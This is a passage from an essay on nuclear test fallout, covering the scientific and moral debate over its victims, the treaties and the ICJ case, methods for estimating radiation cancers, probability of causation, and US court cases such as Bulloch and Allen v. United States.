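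Teller and the physicist Albert Latter made the argument at greater length in a book that year. Assuming that risk is proportional to dose, they estimated that past tests might cause 10,000 cases of leukaemia and bone cancer, though the number could be several times higher, or zero. About 6 million people would die of those diseases over the next thirty years anyway, so no statistician could detect the extra cases. They thought the fairest way to judge fallout was to compare it with familiar dangers and with natural radiation, which people had always lived with.

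Teller and Latter's estimate is a fiftieth of Sakharov's, partly because the two sides counted different people. Sakharov attributed two thirds of the victims to carbon-14, and most of those people were not yet born. Teller and Latter's figure covered two diseases caused by strontium and caesium.

Sakharov replied to the comparison with cosmic rays. The two world wars had added less than 10 percent to the century's death rate, he wrote, but that did not make war normal. He also rejected a comparison with car accidents, arguing that cars raise living standards and kill only when someone is careless, while each bomb is certain to claim victims. This second reply is weaker than the first, because a government that builds a road can predict deaths on it at least as confidently as Sakharov could predict deaths from a bomb.

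But drivers benefit from their own journeys, and they can drive less or vote for a lower speed limit. A person can lose an ounce of weight or take off a watch. A farmer in India or Brazil could not avoid strontium in the soil and had no vote in the countries that put it there. Teller's comparisons help show how big the risk was, but they do not show that anyone had accepted it.

Teller's side could answer that tests which prevented a nuclear war would benefit everybody, including that farmer. That is a serious argument, but it is weaker because there was another way to test. The United States had contained a nuclear explosion underground in Nevada in September 1957. Moving underground would have slowed work on the largest bombs, which were hard to contain, but it would have spared the rest of the world most of the fallout.

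A harder question is whether to add up tiny risks at all. On the risk estimates von Hippel uses, a dose of 1 millisievert raises a person's chance of cancer by about 5 to 20 in 100,000. Someone who considers each person's risk separately will think this minor, whereas someone who adds up the victims will think it an enormous wrong. Both sides agreed that nobody could ever identify the victims. Teller and Latter took this as a sign that the danger was small, but Sakharov saw it as the central moral problem, because it meant that "the crime cannot be punished".

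### Baby teeth and the 1963 treaty

Strontium-90 was easier to explain to the public than carbon-14, because it had no natural background and laboratories could find it in milk and bones. The AEC had been collecting human bones since 1953 in a secret programme called Project Sunshine. Its researchers obtained the bodies and bones of dead babies without asking the parents, and used cover stories to hide why they wanted them. Libby said at a closed meeting in 1955 that anyone who knew how to do "a good job of body snatching" would be serving the country.

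In December 1958 a citizens' committee in St Louis, Missouri, working with local universities, began asking parents for their children's milk teeth. A tooth takes up strontium while it is forming, so its strontium content reflects how much was in the diet of the mother and baby around the time of birth, and the child sheds it naturally a few years later. The committee told parents what the teeth were for and sent each child a badge. By 1970 it had collected about 300,000 teeth.

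The physician Louise Reiss published the first results in 1961. They showed strontium-90 rising in children born during the early 1950s, and later analyses found about 50 times as much in those born in 1963 as in those born in 1950. These findings showed exposure, not illness, and the doses were still small. But they gave parents a measurement from their own children's bodies that did not depend on the agency that ran the tests.

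In August 1963 Reiss's husband Eric, also a doctor, described the findings to senators considering a test ban. The survey's influence is hard to separate from other factors that favoured a ban. Von Hippel gives weight to the worldwide protests and the shock of the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, and UNEP's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016) credits UNSCEAR's first report, of 1958, with laying the scientific grounds for the negotiations. President Kennedy used the moral argument in a televised speech in July 1963, saying that the number of children harmed might seem statistically small, but that this was "not a natural health hazard".

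Sakharov had tried to stop the Soviet tests from inside. In 1961 Khrushchev told him that a leader who listened to people like Sakharov would be "a jellyfish". Test-ban negotiations later stalled over how many inspections each side could make of earth tremors that might be underground tests. Sakharov urged his government to accept a ban that exempted underground tests, and this time it agreed.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and any explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It cut the world's exposure quickly, but it did not stop the arms race, since the Americans and the Soviets each exploded more bombs after 1963 than before. It included nothing for people already exposed, and it did not bind France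 or China, which did not sign and whose later atmospheric tests added 31 megatons.

### Australia and New Zealand against France

From 1968 to 1976 French tests in Polynesia were the largest source of new strontium-90 fallout in the southern hemisphere, according to UNSCEAR's model. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. Australia argued that France was violating Australian sovereignty by depositing fallout on Australian territory without consent, and that Australia had the right to decide whether its people should receive artificial radiation.

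France replied that the fallout was negligible. In 1973 the average person in the southern hemisphere received only about 6 microsieverts from all past tests by every country, a five-hundredth of natural background. But Australia's claim did not depend on proving harm. Trespass is still trespass when it does no damage, and on this view a state may refuse even a tiny risk from a neighbour. Applied strictly, that rule would forbid almost every chimney near a border. Australia's own record was also awkward, because it had let Britain test on its soil in the 1950s without asking the Aboriginal people who lived downwind.

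France denied that the International Court of Justice had jurisdiction and did not appear. In June 1973 the judges voted eight to six for an interim order that France should avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia and New Zealand. France went ahead with its tests that summer, and New Zealand sent a frigate to the test area with a cabinet minister aboard.

In 1974 the French president and his ministers said publicly that the atmospheric tests would end that year. The court decided in December, by nine votes to six, that these statements legally bound France and that Australia and New Zealand had therefore got what they wanted, leaving nothing to decide. Four of the dissenting judges objected that the two countries had also asked for a ruling that the tests were unlawful. The court never gave that ruling, which could have supported claims for past fallout. When France resumed underground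 testing in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its case, but the court held that the 1974 decision concerned only atmospheric tests.

### Starfish Prime

The tests also changed the space around the earth. On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb, Starfish Prime, about 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific. Its pulse of radio energy was much stronger than expected and knocked out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.

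In 1962, the earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from Starfish Prime, an American nuclear test in space, in an artificial radiation belt, parts of which lasted for years. The electrons damaged the solar cells and electronics of satellites that passed through them. Several failed, including Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite. Telstar, which relayed the first live television pictures across the Atlantic, was launched the day after the explosion and broke down within months. Soviet high-altitude tests that autumn also added to the radiation.

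Scientists, including the British radio astronomer Bernard Lovell, had objected beforehand. The American government had assured them that any effect on the natural radiation belts would be small and brief. As at Bravo, officials relied on a prediction about something nobody had measured, and this time other countries' property was at stake. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in space.

### Project West Ford

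Project West Ford, which involved no radiation, was a project to put a belt of copper needles around the earth to reflect radio signals. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory proposed it because the US military feared losing its long-distance communications if an enemy cut the undersea cables and a high-altitude nuclear explosion disrupted the radio signals that bounce off the upper atmosphere. Each needle was just under 2 centimetres long, half the wavelength of the signals it was meant to reflect.

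Astronomers feared that the needles would interfere with their telescopes, and that larger belts would follow if the first one worked. In August 1961 the International Astronomical Union resolved that no group had the right to change the earth's environment significantly without international study and agreement. The American government consulted its own scientific advisers, published the plans and chose an orbit from which the pressure of sunlight would bring the needles down within a few years. It also promised to launch no more until scientists had studied the results. It did not offer other countries a say in whether to launch.

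The first attempt, in October 1961, failed because the needles did not spread out. In May 1963 a second launch released about 480 million of them. They relayed signals between California and Massachusetts, and astronomers could barely detect them. Most have since fallen back to Earth, though a few clumps remain in orbit. The engineers had predicted the needles' effects correctly, but this did not resolve the astronomers' other objection, that one country had made the decision alone.

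The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 partly met this objection. Under Article IX, a state that has reason to believe its planned space activity could cause harmful interference with other states' peaceful activities must consult them before going ahead. A state worried about another's plans may also request consultations. But the launching state judges for itself whether it has reason to expect interference, and the states it consults cannot stop the launch. The article would probably not have obliged the United States to consult anyone about West Ford, because its engineers expected no harmful interference.

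## How the harm of fallout is estimated and attributed

Researchers still have to calculate how many people fallout harms, as Sakharov and Teller did, because they cannot count them. They estimate how much radioactive material landed in a place, how it reached people, what dose it gave them, how much that dose raised their risk, and how many extra cases result. Errors at each step carry over into the next.

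### From fallout on the ground to a number of cancers

The US National Cancer Institute estimated how much iodine-131 from the Nevada tests fell on each of 3,094 counties. It relied mainly on sheets of sticky film that caught falling dust at 40 to 95 stations across the country, so most of the county figures are interpolations.

Philippe, Alzner and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests*, simulated the fallout from 94 tests using reconstructed weather records. They found that Trinity's fallout reached 46 states within ten days. For bombs on towers, 59 percent of their county figures were within a factor of two of those from the National Cancer Institute (NCI), and 97 percent were within a factor of ten. For bombs that exploded high in the air, the usual assumption about particle sizes gave deposits far below the NCI's, so they changed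 the assumption until the two sets agreed. That agreement is therefore not independent evidence that either set is right. When they ran Trinity ten more times with slightly different weather, the results varied most at Albuquerque, the station nearest the test site, where errors matter most because people near the site received the highest doses.

The same deposit can give people very different doses depending on what they eat. *Thyroid doses estimated for a cohort of people exposed to fallout*, a 2025 reconstruction for the Semipalatinsk site, assumes that cows were eating only fresh grass when the first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949. It assumes that fresh grass made up a quarter of their diet in early October 1954 and none of it by the end of that month, so a test then put far less iodine into milk. *Assessment of Differentiated Thyroid Carcinomas in French Polynesia After Atmospheric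 Nuclear Tests* (de Vathaire, Zidane and colleagues, 2023) attributes most of the thyroid dose there to leafy vegetables. The researchers had to ask people what they had eaten forty or fifty years earlier, and someone with cancer may try harder to remember than someone without it.

Researchers then convert what people ate, drank and breathed into doses. *Estimated Radiation Doses Received by New Mexico Residents from the 1945 Trinity Nuclear Test* (Simon, Bouville and colleagues, 2020) estimates doses to five organs from 63 radioactive substances, for typical people of each age, county and ethnic group. A real family could have received much more or less. Secrecy can also distort dose estimates. The first estimates for French Polynesia used summaries that France had sent to UNSCEAR. After France declassified the original reports in 2013, the average estimated thyroid dose rose from 2.7 to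 4.7 milligrays, although the highest estimate stayed at about 36.

The next step requires an estimate of risk. Excess relative risk (ERR) is the proportional increase in a disease rate due to exposure, so an ERR of 0.5 means 50 percent more cases than without the exposure. In 1995 Elaine Ron and colleagues pooled seven studies of people whose thyroids had been exposed to external radiation. For those exposed before the age of 15, they found an ERR of 7.7 per gray (95 percent confidence interval 2.1 to 28.7). Two estimates for children who took in radioactive iodine after the Chernobyl accident are similar, at 4.5 and 7.4.

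The average covers large differences between children. *Major Factors Affecting Incidence of Childhood Thyroid Cancer in Belarus* notes that the ERR was five times higher for babies under one than for children of 10 to 14, and that the data fitted a straight line only down to about 0.1 gray. Most people downwind received less than that, so their estimated risk relies on the linear no-threshold model.

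Finally, researchers multiply the risk by the number of cancers that would have occurred anyway:

extra cases = cases expected without fallout × ERR per gray × dose in grays

If 10 thyroid cancers would normally occur in a group of children who each received 0.01 gray, the estimated number of extra cases is 10 × 7.7 × 0.01, or about 0.8. The result depends on the normal cancer rate, which few places near test sites recorded well. De Vathaire and colleagues projected 29 extra thyroid cancers in French Polynesia using local rates, but only 15 using a different program with Japanese rates and life expectancy.

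### Probability of causation

A patient or a court usually wants to know whether fallout caused one particular cancer. The usual answer is the probability of causation (PC), which France's compensation committee once used to judge claims:

PC = ERR / (1 + ERR)

Using Ron's figure, a child whose thyroid received 0.1 gray has an ERR of 0.77. For every 100 thyroid cancers that would have occurred without radiation, a group of such children would have 177. For each of the 177 patients, the formula gives a PC of 77 out of 177, or 43.5 percent. At 0.2 gray the ERR is 1.54 and the PC is 154 out of 254, or about 61 percent. The PC passes 50 percent when the ERR passes 1, at about 0.13 gray using Ron's figure.

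The table repeats the calculation with both ends of Ron's confidence interval. The first two doses are the approximate average childhood dose and the highest dose in the French Polynesian study.

| Thyroid dose in childhood | PC at 2.1 per gray | PC at 7.7 per gray | PC at 28.7 per gray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 gray | 0.6% | 2% | 8% |
| 0.036 gray | 7% | 22% | 51% |
| 0.1 gray | 17% | 43.5% | 74% |
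| 0.2 gray | 30% | 61% | 85% |

The US National Institutes of Health first published estimates of the probability of causation (PC) in 1985, and South Korea has used the method for workers' claims since 2005 (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018, *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation*). If an official must find that radiation more likely than not caused the cancer, a claimant with a dose of 0.1 gray could win or lose depending on which value within the confidence interval the official uses.

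The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised a deeper objection in the late 1980s. The formula gives the proportion of cases that are extra, but radiation can also bring forward a cancer that would have developed later. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* points out that courts count this as causing the disease. Suppose 100 people would have developed a cancer at 70, but radiation makes them develop it at 60. By the age of 80, there are 100 cases with or without radiation. The excess is zero, so the formula gives a PC of zero, although each person lost ten healthy years to radiation.

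Comparing cancer rates at each age would reveal some of this, but not whose cancer came early. The formula therefore gives only a lower bound, even when the data are good and the patient is typical of the people studied. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean judgement, concludes from this that a PC below 50 percent does not show that radiation probably wasn't the cause.

The formula also gives an average. A PC of 43.5 percent could mean that radiation caused 77 of the 177 cancers and had nothing to do with the rest, perhaps because some children were genetically more sensitive. It could also mean that each cancer had the same 43.5 percent chance of being caused by radiation. Studies of disease rates can't distinguish these possibilities. The formula is still a reasonable way to treat people with similar doses alike, but rejecting a claim at 43.5 percent does not prove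 that fallout did not cause the cancer.

### Why most studies find so little

The 180,000 people around the Nevada site had a collective dose of about 500 person-sieverts from radiation outside the body. *Is It Safe?*, a report by Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that campaigns against nuclear weapons, cites the US National Academies' estimate of about one extra solid cancer per 10,000 people for each millisievert. At that rate, the dose would cause about 50 extra cancers. If four in ten people develop cancer at some point, about 72,000 of the 180,000 would do so anyway. Chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 270, so no study could detect the extra 50.

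Researchers have a better chance of detecting an effect on leukaemia and childhood thyroid cancer, which are rare and respond strongly to radiation. In 1979 Joseph Lyon and colleagues at the University of Utah compared leukaemia deaths among children in the counties with the most fallout. Children who grew up during the tests died of leukaemia 2.44 times as often as those born too early or too late to be heavily exposed (95 percent confidence interval 1.18 to 5.03). But the rate among the less exposed children was oddly low, about half the national rate, and the rate among the exposed children was only slightly above the national rate. In 1984 Charles Land and colleagues at the NCI analysed another set of death records and attributed the apparent effect to an unusually low rate in southern Utah in the late 1940s.

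In 1990 Walter Stevens, Lyon and others used a better design, comparing 1,177 people who had died of leukaemia with 5,330 who had died of other causes. They used Mormon church records to trace where each person had lived and estimated each person's bone marrow dose. Overall, leukaemia was slightly more common at higher doses, but this could have been due to chance. The clearest effect was among people under 20 during the tests who died of acute leukaemia before 1964. The odds in the highest dose group were 7.8 times those in the lowest, with a confidence interval from 1.9 to 32. One would expect to see an effect in children and soon after exposure, so this result is more convincing than the 1979 one, but the wide interval shows that it rests on very few deaths.

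The thyroid evidence from Utah is stronger. Richard Kerber and colleagues (1993) followed 2,473 people first examined as schoolchildren in Utah, Nevada and Arizona in the 1960s. The Utah children had received an average of 0.17 gray to the thyroid. The researchers found 19 thyroid tumours, eight of them cancers, and the risk of a tumour rose by 0.7 percent per milligray, an ERR of 7 per gray, which is close to Ron's figure. The increase was not statistically significant for the cancers alone. Lyon's group later found errors in the computer program that had calculated the doses. Their corrected analysis in 2006 put the ERR for tumours at 13 per gray, with an interval from about 3 to 69. Correcting the doses strengthened the finding in Utah but weakened it in French Polynesia. An earlier phase of the French Polynesian study had linked thyroid cancer to fallout, but the link was no longer significant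 once the researchers applied the new doses to the same people.

De Vathaire and colleagues compared 395 Polynesians with thyroid cancer and 555 without. The two groups had average thyroid doses of 4.7 and 4.6 milligrays, and the researchers found no clear link between dose and cancer. The patients had received an average of 2.9 milligrays before the age of 15, which at Ron's figure would raise their risk by about 2 percent. A study of 950 people can't detect a 2 percent increase, so the result does not show that the tests were harmless. In one analysis, the researchers left out small tumours that might have gone unnoticed if doctors had not been looking for them. They reported a significant increase in risk, but the confidence interval they give includes zero.

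Cancers can also be wrongly attributed to fallout. *Cancer mortality in French Polynesia between 1984 and 1992* found more thyroid cancer deaths among Polynesians than among Maoris or Hawaiians. But all 14 people who died were at least 20 when the atmospheric tests began, and the cancers that radioactive iodine causes appear mainly in people exposed as children.

### Projections for whole populations

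A projection applies the chain of calculations to everyone who lived in a place. Nobody observes the extra cancers it estimates, so its accuracy depends on the doses and risks the researchers assume. The table gives four projections.

| Projection | People covered | Extra cancers | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI, Nevada iodine-131 (doses published 1997) | Everyone in the United States in the 1950s | About 49,000, thyroid only | 11,300 to 212,000 |
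| NCI, Marshall Islands (2010) | About 25,000 islanders | About 170, all types | Wide, and different for each group of atolls |
| NCI, Trinity (2020) | New Mexicans alive in July 1945 | Several hundred, mostly thyroid | 290 to 1,000 |
| De Vathaire and colleagues (2023) | People in French Polynesia during the atmospheric tests | 29, thyroid only | 8 to 97 |

Congress asked the NCI for the iodine-131 study in the early 1980s, but the institute did not publish it until 1997, forty years after the heaviest fallout. It estimated that the average American had received about 0.02 gray to the thyroid, and young children several times more. The estimated 49,000 extra thyroid cancers would add to about 400,000 expected in the same population without the fallout. The upper estimate of extra cancers is nearly 19 times the lower one, which is still in the thousands.

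The Marshall Islands projection depended heavily on the dose estimates. In 2004 the NCI provisionally estimated that fallout would cause about 530 extra cancers there. After its researchers reconstructed the doses atoll by atoll, they reduced the figure to about 170, on top of about 10,600 cancers expected without the tests. Fallout accounted for about 55 percent of the projected cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and neighbouring Ailinginae, 10 percent among the 157 on Utrik, and less than 1 percent among the 22,500 on the southern atolls.

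*Projected Cancer Risks to Residents of New Mexico from Exposure to Trinity* (Cahoon, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses only doses from the first year, when people received over 90 percent of their lifetime dose. The National Security Archive reports that five counties had more than 70 percent of the extra cases and that fallout might account for nearly 10 percent of the thyroid cancers in the state's 1945 population. A good cancer registry might have detected a share that large. But AP reported that New Mexico lacked complete records for the first decades after the test, so nobody can know whether cancer rates changed.

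### Soldiers at the tests

In 1980 Glyn Caldwell and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control reported nine leukaemias among 3,224 men who had taken part in the Smoky test, against an expected 3.5. The men's badges had recorded an average of about 5 millisieverts, which should have added only a small fraction of one case. The badges may have missed most of the dose, which is plausible for men who breathed in dust. The excess may also have arisen by chance, because the researchers studied Smoky after a veteran with leukaemia came forward, and choosing a group because of a suspicious case makes finding a chance cluster more likely. The men had no more cancers overall than expected.

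A much larger study suggests that chance is the explanation. In 2022 John Boice and colleagues published results for 114,270 men from eight test series, some of whom they had followed for 65 years. The men's average recorded dose was 6 millisieverts. Deaths from leukaemia and the other main cancers did not rise with dose, and the study was large enough to rule out risks several times higher than those found in other research.

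The study does not rule out a small risk. Soldiers are healthier than average when they enlist, so comparing them with the general population can hide some harm. The analysis by dose avoids this problem but relies on the badges and reconstructed records. According to *Ionizing radiation exposure during adulthood*, deaths from brain cancer fell so steeply with dose that the estimated rate would be negative at 100 milligrays. A negative rate is impossible, so the study's other results at doses this low also need caution. In a separate study of 21,357 British test participants, brain cancer was about as common as among other servicemen, but only 8 percent of the men had any recorded dose.

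### Why worldwide estimates run into the millions

In 1991 a commission set up by International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War estimated that fallout would cause 430,000 cancer deaths worldwide by 2000 and 2.4 million eventually. It multiplied UNSCEAR's collective doses, 5.44 million person-sieverts up to 2000 and 30.44 million in total, by a risk of about 8 percent per sievert. Norwegian People's Aid combines this estimate with later ones to predict, in its press release *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities*, at least two million deaths from cancer and a similar number from heart attacks and strokes. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) adds the two figures to get at least four million premature deaths.

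These totals are consistent with the small numbers from Polynesia and New Mexico because they come from the same linear method, applied to everyone on earth and to people not yet born. The collective dose is 50 times that of the Chernobyl accident. About 85 percent of it comes from carbon-14, so if the estimates are right, most of the victims will live in the future. For carbon-14 alone, von Hippel calculated between 1.3 and 5.2 million serious illnesses, about half of them fatal at today's survival rates. He noted that he had assumed a future population of 10 billion and left out the ordinary carbon from fossil fuels, which dilutes carbon-14 and reduces the dose.

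The estimated total depends on several choices. Using the National Academies' more recent risk estimate of about 5 percent per sievert would reduce the deaths up to 2000 from 430,000 to about 270,000. Some official bodies halve the risk for doses received slowly, but Norwegian People's Aid argues that newer studies of nuclear workers do not justify this. Including heart disease doubles the total, but this is the weakest part of the estimate because most of the evidence comes from doses far above those of worldwide fallout. The evidence is mixed even near Semipalatinsk. *Long-Term Exposure to Ionizing Radiation from the Semipalatinsk Nuclear Test Site* (2025) found higher death rates from heart and circulatory disease in the exposed group between 1960 and 1980, but not later, and over the whole period these diseases made up a larger share of deaths in the unexposed group.

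In 2012 UNSCEAR advised against multiplying very small doses by very large populations to predict numbers of victims, because nobody has measured the risk at those doses. This advice does not imply that fallout killed no one. Norwegian People's Aid says the evidence is conclusive that no dose is safe, which is a stronger claim than the data allow. If the linear model holds at doses of about a millisievert, it is reasonable to say that worldwide fallout has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people and might eventually kill millions. AFP's *They poisoned us* (2026) went further when it reported that hundreds of thousands "are known to have already died", which nobody could know.

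### Victims whom nobody can name

If fallout is expected to cause 29 extra thyroid cancers in French Polynesia, the chance that it causes none is less than one in a trillion. Yet on Ron's central estimate, even the most heavily exposed person in the Polynesian study could not show that fallout was more likely than not the cause of their cancer.

A rule that demands such proof gives odd results. If 100 thyroid cancer patients had each received 0.1 gray as children, radiation would have caused about 43 of the cancers, but all 100 patients would lose their claims. At 0.2 gray each, all 100 would win, including about 39 whose cancers had other causes. In the Marshall Islands, a cancer patient who had been on Rongelap in 1954 could just about meet the standard. But the NCI's percentages imply that roughly half of all the extra cancers occurred on the southern atolls, where no patient could come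 close. A government that exposes many people slightly is therefore safer from lawsuits than one that exposes a few people heavily, even if it causes more cancers. This is a good reason to prefer presumptive compensation to individual proof.

An official in Nevada in 1953 could truthfully have told each resident that fallout would almost certainly not harm them, and told the region as a whole that it would probably kill some of its people. The first statement is mainly what a person needs to hear when consenting to the risk only for himself, but people deciding together whether to accept a test site need to hear the second, because they are deciding for one another and for their children. The Atomic Energy Commission's booklets offered only the individual reassurance.

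## How the American government avoided liability in court

Americans who blamed fallout for their illnesses had to show that it was the probable cause and find a way to sue the federal government, which no one may sue without its consent. This rule, called sovereign immunity, comes from English law, under which nobody could sue the king in his own courts. Before 1946, most people injured by a careless federal employee could only ask Congress to pass a bill paying them.

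The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 let people sue the United States for its employees' negligence as if it were a private person. But the Act kept the government's immunity for any claim based on a "discretionary function or duty", "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". Under this discretionary function exception, people cannot sue over the government's policy choices, even bad ones. Congress did not define "discretionary function", so the courts had to decide what counted as a policy choice.

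### From fertiliser to polio vaccine

In 1947 two ships carrying ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded at Texas City, Texas, and killed more than 500 people. The fertiliser came from an urgent government programme to feed Germany, Japan and Korea. Victims argued that officials had failed to test it properly or warn the town. In *Dalehite v. United States* (1953) the Supreme Court found that every decision they complained about was discretionary, from the cabinet's decision to export the fertiliser down to the temperature at which it was bagged.

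Some lower courts later read the exception more narrowly, as covering high-level planning but not day-to-day operations. The Supreme Court rejected that distinction in June 1984 in *Varig Airlines*, a case about federal inspectors who had approved aircraft that later caught fire. It held that the exception depended on the nature of the decision, not the rank of the person who made it.

In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), about a baby who caught polio from a vaccine, the Supreme Court set out a two-step test for when the exception applies. Courts first ask whether the official had any choice, since an official who breaks a specific rule has not exercised discretion. If there was a choice, they ask whether it was the kind that Congress meant to protect. The Tenth Circuit (1997), the federal appeals court that covers Utah, summarised the exception as protecting only decisions "based on considerations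 of public policy". The family's case could proceed because it alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without test data that the rules required. By 1988 the courts had already decided the main fallout cases.

### The sheep ranchers' case

The Utah ranchers whose sheep died after the 1953 tests sued in February 1955. Of 11,710 sheep grazing in the area, 1,420 ewes and 2,970 lambs had died. The government claimed immunity, but Judge A. Sherman Christensen refused to dismiss the case. In his view, the government could be liable for how it carried out the tests, even if the decision to test was protected.

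In *Bulloch v. United States*, Christensen (1956) found that officials should have located the herds and warned the herders in time, but did neither. However, he ruled that radiation had not caused the losses. The government's experts testified that the doses were far too low, and two of the three veterinarians who had first suspected radiation had changed their minds. The herders and their dogs and horses seemed unharmed, although other horses in the area had beta burns.

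In 1979 congressional hearings on the tests revealed secret documents. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb tests* reported that a House subcommittee had concluded that the government lied about the dangers of fallout. The ranchers went back to court before the same judge. In a new ruling in *Bulloch v. United States*, Christensen (1982) found that the government had committed "a fraud upon the court" in 1956.

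The most important evidence was a study from the AEC's Hanford laboratory, where scientists had fed radioactive iodine to pregnant ewes. In one group, four of nine lambs were stillborn, and the others weighed about 2 kilograms, half the normal weight. Their mothers had too little milk. A veterinarian who examined the Utah flocks in 1953 had also described stunted lambs, many of them born dead, and ewes with little or no milk. But the AEC's report stated that the Utah sheep showed none of the damage seen in the experiments, and it listed the lamb study only in its references. Leo Bustad, who ran the study, explained that the AEC had asked him only about premature births. Only about 20 of the lambs the ranchers lost were premature, while more than 2,300 were born at full term.

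Christensen also found that the government had put pressure on witnesses. Bernard Trum, an army veterinarian who helped prepare the defence, drafted a "model letter" for Robert Thompsett, the veterinarian who had blamed the AEC for "great losses". The letter withdrew that opinion, and Thompsett signed it with minor changes. When the ranchers' lawyers asked in writing whether anyone in the investigation had disagreed with the AEC's report, the government answered that it knew of nobody "who now disagrees". Christensen considered this answer untrue and deliberately evasive.

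The judge found no broad conspiracy or motive of personal gain, only a wish to protect the tests from interference. He ordered a new trial without deciding whether fallout had killed the sheep.

The ranchers never got that trial, because the Tenth Circuit reversed the ruling by five votes to two in *Bulloch v. United States* (1985). Judge Seth wrote that the ranchers had had access to all the evidence in 1956 and had chosen how to use it. They had the veterinarians' original reports, and the AEC's report told them where to find the Hanford data. He added that the Hanford ewes had damaged thyroids and the Utah ewes did not, so the experts had good reason to see no similarity. In his view, fraud on the court means corrupting the court itself, and a party's false statements or perjury do not qualify.

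Judge Monroe McKay dissented. He argued that what mattered was whether the government had tried to make the ranchers less likely to find the lamb study, not whether more diligent ranchers could have found it. He thought the judge who had heard the witnesses was in the best position to decide this. Seth's point about thyroids is a good reason to doubt that iodine killed the sheep, but it does not rebut the charge of deception. McKay had the stronger argument on that question, because the government's lawyers let the court believe that the experts were unanimous when the lawyers had reason to know otherwise.

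### Allen v. United States: the trial

In August 1979 people with cancer, and relatives of people who had died of it, filed a separate lawsuit, which eventually had 1,192 claimants. Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 of the claims in late 1982 as test cases for the rest. In May 1984 he issued a 489-page typed opinion.

In *Allen v. United States*, Jenkins (1984) distinguished between policy and operations, a distinction the Supreme Court rejected the following month. He held that the government could be liable for how its staff ran the safety programme. On the day of the Harry test, the instruments of Frank Butrico, the AEC's monitor in St George, went off the scale at 350 milliroentgens an hour. One hour at that rate exceeded what site workers could normally receive in a week. Butrico showered repeatedly and changed his clothes, but nobody advised the residents to do the same. A safety manual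 for site workers recommended washing skin with soap and washing clothes three times in hot water with Tide, an ordinary detergent. Jenkins thought that no reasonable dairy farmer would have refused to use stored feed for a few weeks if officials had explained why.

He wrote that "there is just nothing wrong with telling the American people the truth". Officials had denied residents the chance to protect themselves and their children and to decide whether to stay or leave, a choice that site workers had been able to make with reasonable information.

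Jenkins also found the monitoring negligent. Officials had made no serious effort to measure the radioactive material inside residents' bodies, and had decided not to test milk for fear of alarming the public. As a result, nobody could know what dose any particular claimant had received.

### How Jenkins dealt with proof of cause

A tumour caused by radiation cannot be told apart from one with another cause, so claimants often have only statistical evidence. Ball (1985), in *The Problems and Prospects of Fashioning a Remedy for Radiation Injury Plaintiffs*, calls this an indirect or indeterminate causal relationship. Claimants must usually show that the alleged cause is more likely than not. Under that rule, they would all lose unless fallout had more than doubled the rate of their disease.

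Jenkins rejected that use of the numbers. In his view, if a defendant negligently exposes an identifiable group to radiation, and one of its members develops a disease that fits the exposure, a judge may conclude that the radiation caused it unless the defendant offers persuasive proof to the contrary. He listed three basic facts for a claimant to establish:

- The claimant had probably received more radiation from the tests than natural background.
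- The claimant had a disease that radiation is known to cause.
- The claimant had lived near the test site at some time between 1951 and 1962.

A judge could also consider the estimated dose, the person's age at exposure, the sensitivity of the organ, the delay before the disease appeared, and any excess of cases in the area.

Jenkins borrowed the idea of shifting the burden of proof from *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case in which two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction and a pellet hit a man in the eye. Nobody could tell whose pellet it was, so the court required each hunter to prove that it was not his. Jenkins thought the government's failure to monitor people, which had destroyed the best evidence, was a further reason to shift the burden in *Allen*.

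The analogy is imperfect because one of the hunters had certainly caused the injury, while most cancers near the test site would have occurred without any tests. The three basic facts would fit thousands of people whose cancers had nothing to do with fallout, but Jenkins did not decide the claims on those facts alone. He rejected 14 of the 24, upheld nine and left one unresolved. Most of the successful claims concerned leukaemia.

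Jenkins made a statistical mistake. Scientists usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large 5 percent of the time or less. He rightly said that a result just outside this limit does not prove there was no effect. But he took a figure of 1 in 19 to mean an 18 in 19 probability that the result was not due to chance. The figure is only how often chance would produce such a result if radiation had no effect. The probability that radiation was responsible also depends on other evidence, such as the dose.

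### The appeal and a reluctant judge

In April 1987 the Tenth Circuit overturned the nine awards without considering whether fallout had caused the cancers or whether officials had been negligent. Judge Logan (1987), in *Allen v. United States*, held that the *Varig* decision settled the matter. The law required the AEC to protect health but let it decide how, so its safety and information plans were policy decisions. The claimants could not point to any specific instruction that staff had ignored. They argued only that the government could have made better plans, which Logan called "probably correct" but "insufficient" for liability.

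McKay, who had dissented in *Bulloch*, agreed with the result because he thought he had no choice. He wrote that two hundred years after Americans "threw out King George III", the rule that "the king can do no wrong" still prevailed in all but trivial matters. The Act, as the Supreme Court now read it, was "largely a false promise" except for minor car accidents and perhaps some medical negligence. He thought the evidence fully supported the trial judge's findings on negligence and cause, and that cancer victims had "borne alone the costs of the AEC's choices". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to LSU Law's *Atomic Fallout Cases*.

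### Soldiers, miners and contractors

In *Feres v. United States* (1950), a case about a barracks fire and army surgery, the Supreme Court also barred members of the armed forces from suing the government for injuries connected with their service. The Act itself excludes only claims from wartime combat, but the Court reasoned partly that soldiers already had a system of benefits.

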